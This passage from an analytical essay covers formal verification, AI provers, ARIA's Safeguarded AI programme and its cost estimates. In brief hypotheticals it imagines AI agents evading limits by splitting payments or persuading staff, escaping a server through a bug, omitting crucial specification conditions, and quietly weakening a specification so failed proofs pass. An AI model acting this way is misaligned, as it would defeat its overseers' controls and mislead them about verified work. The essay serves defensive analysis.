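The browsers' cryptography and Amazon's software, which did not come from AI safety programmes, show that this kind of tool can succeed when a large organisation badly needs a component to be right and can pay specialists for years. Nora Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters that formal methods have not become standard in industry. AI provers may make them practical for more organisations. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) report in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that their company translates production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and uses Aristotle and Aleph to find the proofs.

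### Specifications without proofs

A precise specification can be useful even if nobody proves that the code meets it. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for keeping trusted records on several servers, was already in service when its engineers wrote formal specifications for it. The work uncovered serious bugs in how the servers reach agreement, and the engineers fixed them before any customer noticed (*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, 2024).

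AI can now do much of this. A system called Specula reads a program, writes a specification of its core logic and passes this to a model checker. The model checker explores the possible sequences of events and returns one that leads to a forbidden state. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The model checker exposed 200 of the 249, and the AI noticed the other 49 while reading the code and writing the specification. The researchers had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

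FM-Agent has a language model work out what each part of a program should do and then reason step by step about whether the code does it. No checker examines the reasoning, so the result is not a proof. But the method found 339 bugs in the CCC compiler, compared with 57 when the researchers skipped the step-by-step reasoning and just asked the model whether the code met its specification (*FM-Agent* (2026)).

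A formal specification does not replace testing the code. In 2026 the company Antithesis found bugs in several implementations of Raft, a protocol with a well-known formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a reason to stress this point, but it also thinks engineers would have produced vastly more bugs if they had started without a formal specification.

These benefits probably take the least effort of any in the field, because nobody has to finish a proof. But attackers can also use the tools, as they can any other method of finding bugs.

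### A trillion pounds a year

In its cybersecurity call, ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. It gets this figure by multiplying the yearly cost of cybercrime, which it puts at "multiple trillions", by the 30–40% it attributes to attacks on software alone.

For the first figure ARIA cites a European Commission document from 2019, which put the cost in 2020 at £5 trillion, double the cost in 2015. The Commission's number was therefore a forecast. ARIA then assumes another doubling by 2025, a projection it openly calls naive. If the cost had instead risen by the same number of pounds as before, it would have reached £7.5 trillion:

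| Yearly cost of cybercrime | 30% of it | 40% of it |
|---|---|---|
| £5 trillion (the Commission's figure for 2020) | £1.5 trillion | £2 trillion |
| £7.5 trillion (same rise in pounds) | £2.25 trillion | £3 trillion |
| £10 trillion (another doubling) | £3 trillion | £4 trillion |

All six results are above a trillion, so the estimate holds even if the projection is off by a fair amount. It would not hold if the Commission's figure were several times too high, which is possible. World output in 2025 was very roughly £90 trillion, and it is hard to believe that cybercrime cost the equivalent of a ninth of that.

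The 30–40% figure is less reliable. ARIA takes it from two annual reports on security breaches, by Google Cloud and Verizon, and such reports mainly count breaches rather than measure their cost. If attacks on software make up 35% of breaches but cost half as much as other breaches on average, their share of the cost is 21%. If they cost twice as much, it is 52%. Much cybercrime also involves no breach, as when a criminal talks someone into sending money. These losses add to the total cost but would not appear in a count of breaches, so the true share is probably lower than the reports suggest.

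Even if ARIA's figure is correct, it measures the value of a complete solution, as ARIA's wording allows. Suppose verified components replaced the software responsible for a tenth of the losses in the table, and half of the attackers they stopped found another way in. The saving would be 5% of the losses, or between £75 billion and £200 billion a year. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody has good numbers to replace them. The saving would also arrive slowly, since Amazon needed four years to replace one engine of about 3,300 lines of Java. Adopters would have to pay for the switch, and ARIA does not subtract that cost.

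ARIA could also claim credit for only part of any saving, because work by others would continue if Safeguarded AI closed. Anthropic and Theorem, for example, covered 123 libraries in 2026.

The trillion figure is therefore best read as a rough measure of the problem's size. ARIA hardly needs it to justify a £59 million programme, because that is about 0.004% of £1.5 trillion. If the programme made tools that save the world £1 billion a year available one year sooner, it would repay its cost about 17 times, though it is harder to show that the programme will make any tools available sooner.

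### Whether this reduces the risk from AI

Ammann's argument for hardening software against attackers who use AI does not depend on the gatekeeper. In SoTA Letters she compares the task to the year 2000 problem, when thousands of teams fixed date errors in advance and the expected disaster did not happen. A verified boundary resists an attack in the same way whether a criminal directs the AI system or the system acts against everyone's wishes.

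Machine-checking code also helps when nobody can trust the AI that wrote it. If a specification lets only enrolled devices connect, the AI cannot hide a back door for other devices in a program that passes the checker.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson, who criticised the original plan, also welcomed verified software, but Hatfield-Dodds did not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Dickson's objection that proofs are about symbols and not the world applies here too, because a proof about a program does not show what goals an AI system using it has, or how that system's actions affect people.

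Amazon's use of Cedar to restrict what AI agents may do is a practical test of the disagreement. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, its staff say they have not seen this kind of mathematical guarantee from anyone else. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to £1,000 each. If the restriction works as intended, the agent cannot pay £1,001, but it can still make ten payments of £900 to a fraudster or persuade an employee to raise the limit. A rule about daily totals would stop the ten payments if someone thought to write it. No Cedar rule would stop the agent from persuading the employee, which is the kind of social engineering that ARIA leaves out of "pure cyber".

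How much the tools reduce AI risk therefore depends on how much of that risk involves software flaws. They should help considerably against criminals who use AI to break into infrastructure, and against an AI system that needs a bug to escape from its server. They would do very little about a system that people have willingly put in charge of something important. Hatfield-Dodds is right that somebody still has to work on that problem directly. The software work need not distract from it, since the two need different skills and fewer security holes would give the people working on alignment more room for error.

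ARIA accepts part of the criticism. In its second thesis, it says its approach should not require blind trust in AI agents, but that how much they can help still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". This qualification is important because a hostile agent drafting a specification could leave out a crucial condition. The method is therefore most dependable where people can write or fully understand the specification themselves, as with the list of devices at a waterworks, and least dependable where they need AI to explain it.

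Proofs could also make people careless. Kobeissi uses the phrase "verification theatre" to describe cryptographic libraries, but a similar problem could arise with AI agents. A manager who hears that an agent is "formally verified" might give it permissions that nobody would otherwise approve.

### After 2027

Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, and its tools will need maintainers after that. Existing projects show what this maintenance involves. Cryspen, Bhargavan's company, requires every change to a library to pass verification again before it is merged. According to the Lean project, Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and comparison tests are all up to date. Checking Cedar's proofs takes only about three minutes, but someone has to repair any that fail.

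Both projects have a company behind them. In May 2026, ARIA still listed maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors among the open questions for its own modelling language and platform. An open-source licence lets other people take over the code but doesn't fund their work. Tools that also serve another purpose, such as HASH's commercial software, seem the most likely to survive.

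AI will probably make proofs much easier to repair, but it may also make it easier to weaken a specification until a failed proof goes through. A team might do this just before a release instead of fixing the code, and *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that the change can pass for sound engineering judgement. At the waterworks, a team could make a failed proof about the stolen tablet pass by changing "10 minutes" to "24 hours". An AI agent told to get the proofs working might do the same without asking. *After Cheap Discovery* recommends giving every specification change the same security review as a code change. That seems a minimum, and it would be safer still to prevent the agent that repairs the proofs from editing the specification.

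The remaining obstacle is getting other people to accept a proof. ARIA says a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Cryptography can tie a proof to the exact file on offer if the proof covers the compiled file. The buyer still has to understand what the theorem guarantees, which is harder to standardise.

So far, buyers have used proofs in addition to their usual checks. Amazon built a special compiler partly so that engineers who did not know Dafny could read the Java it produced, and the company still ran months of comparison tests. Regulators in a few industries have gone further. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, has let manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some tests. Most buyers of ordinary software have no comparable rule, so a supplier who pays for a proof usually has to pay for all the testing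 and certification as well. Proofs would spread faster if a regulator or insurer accepted them in place of some of that testing and certification.
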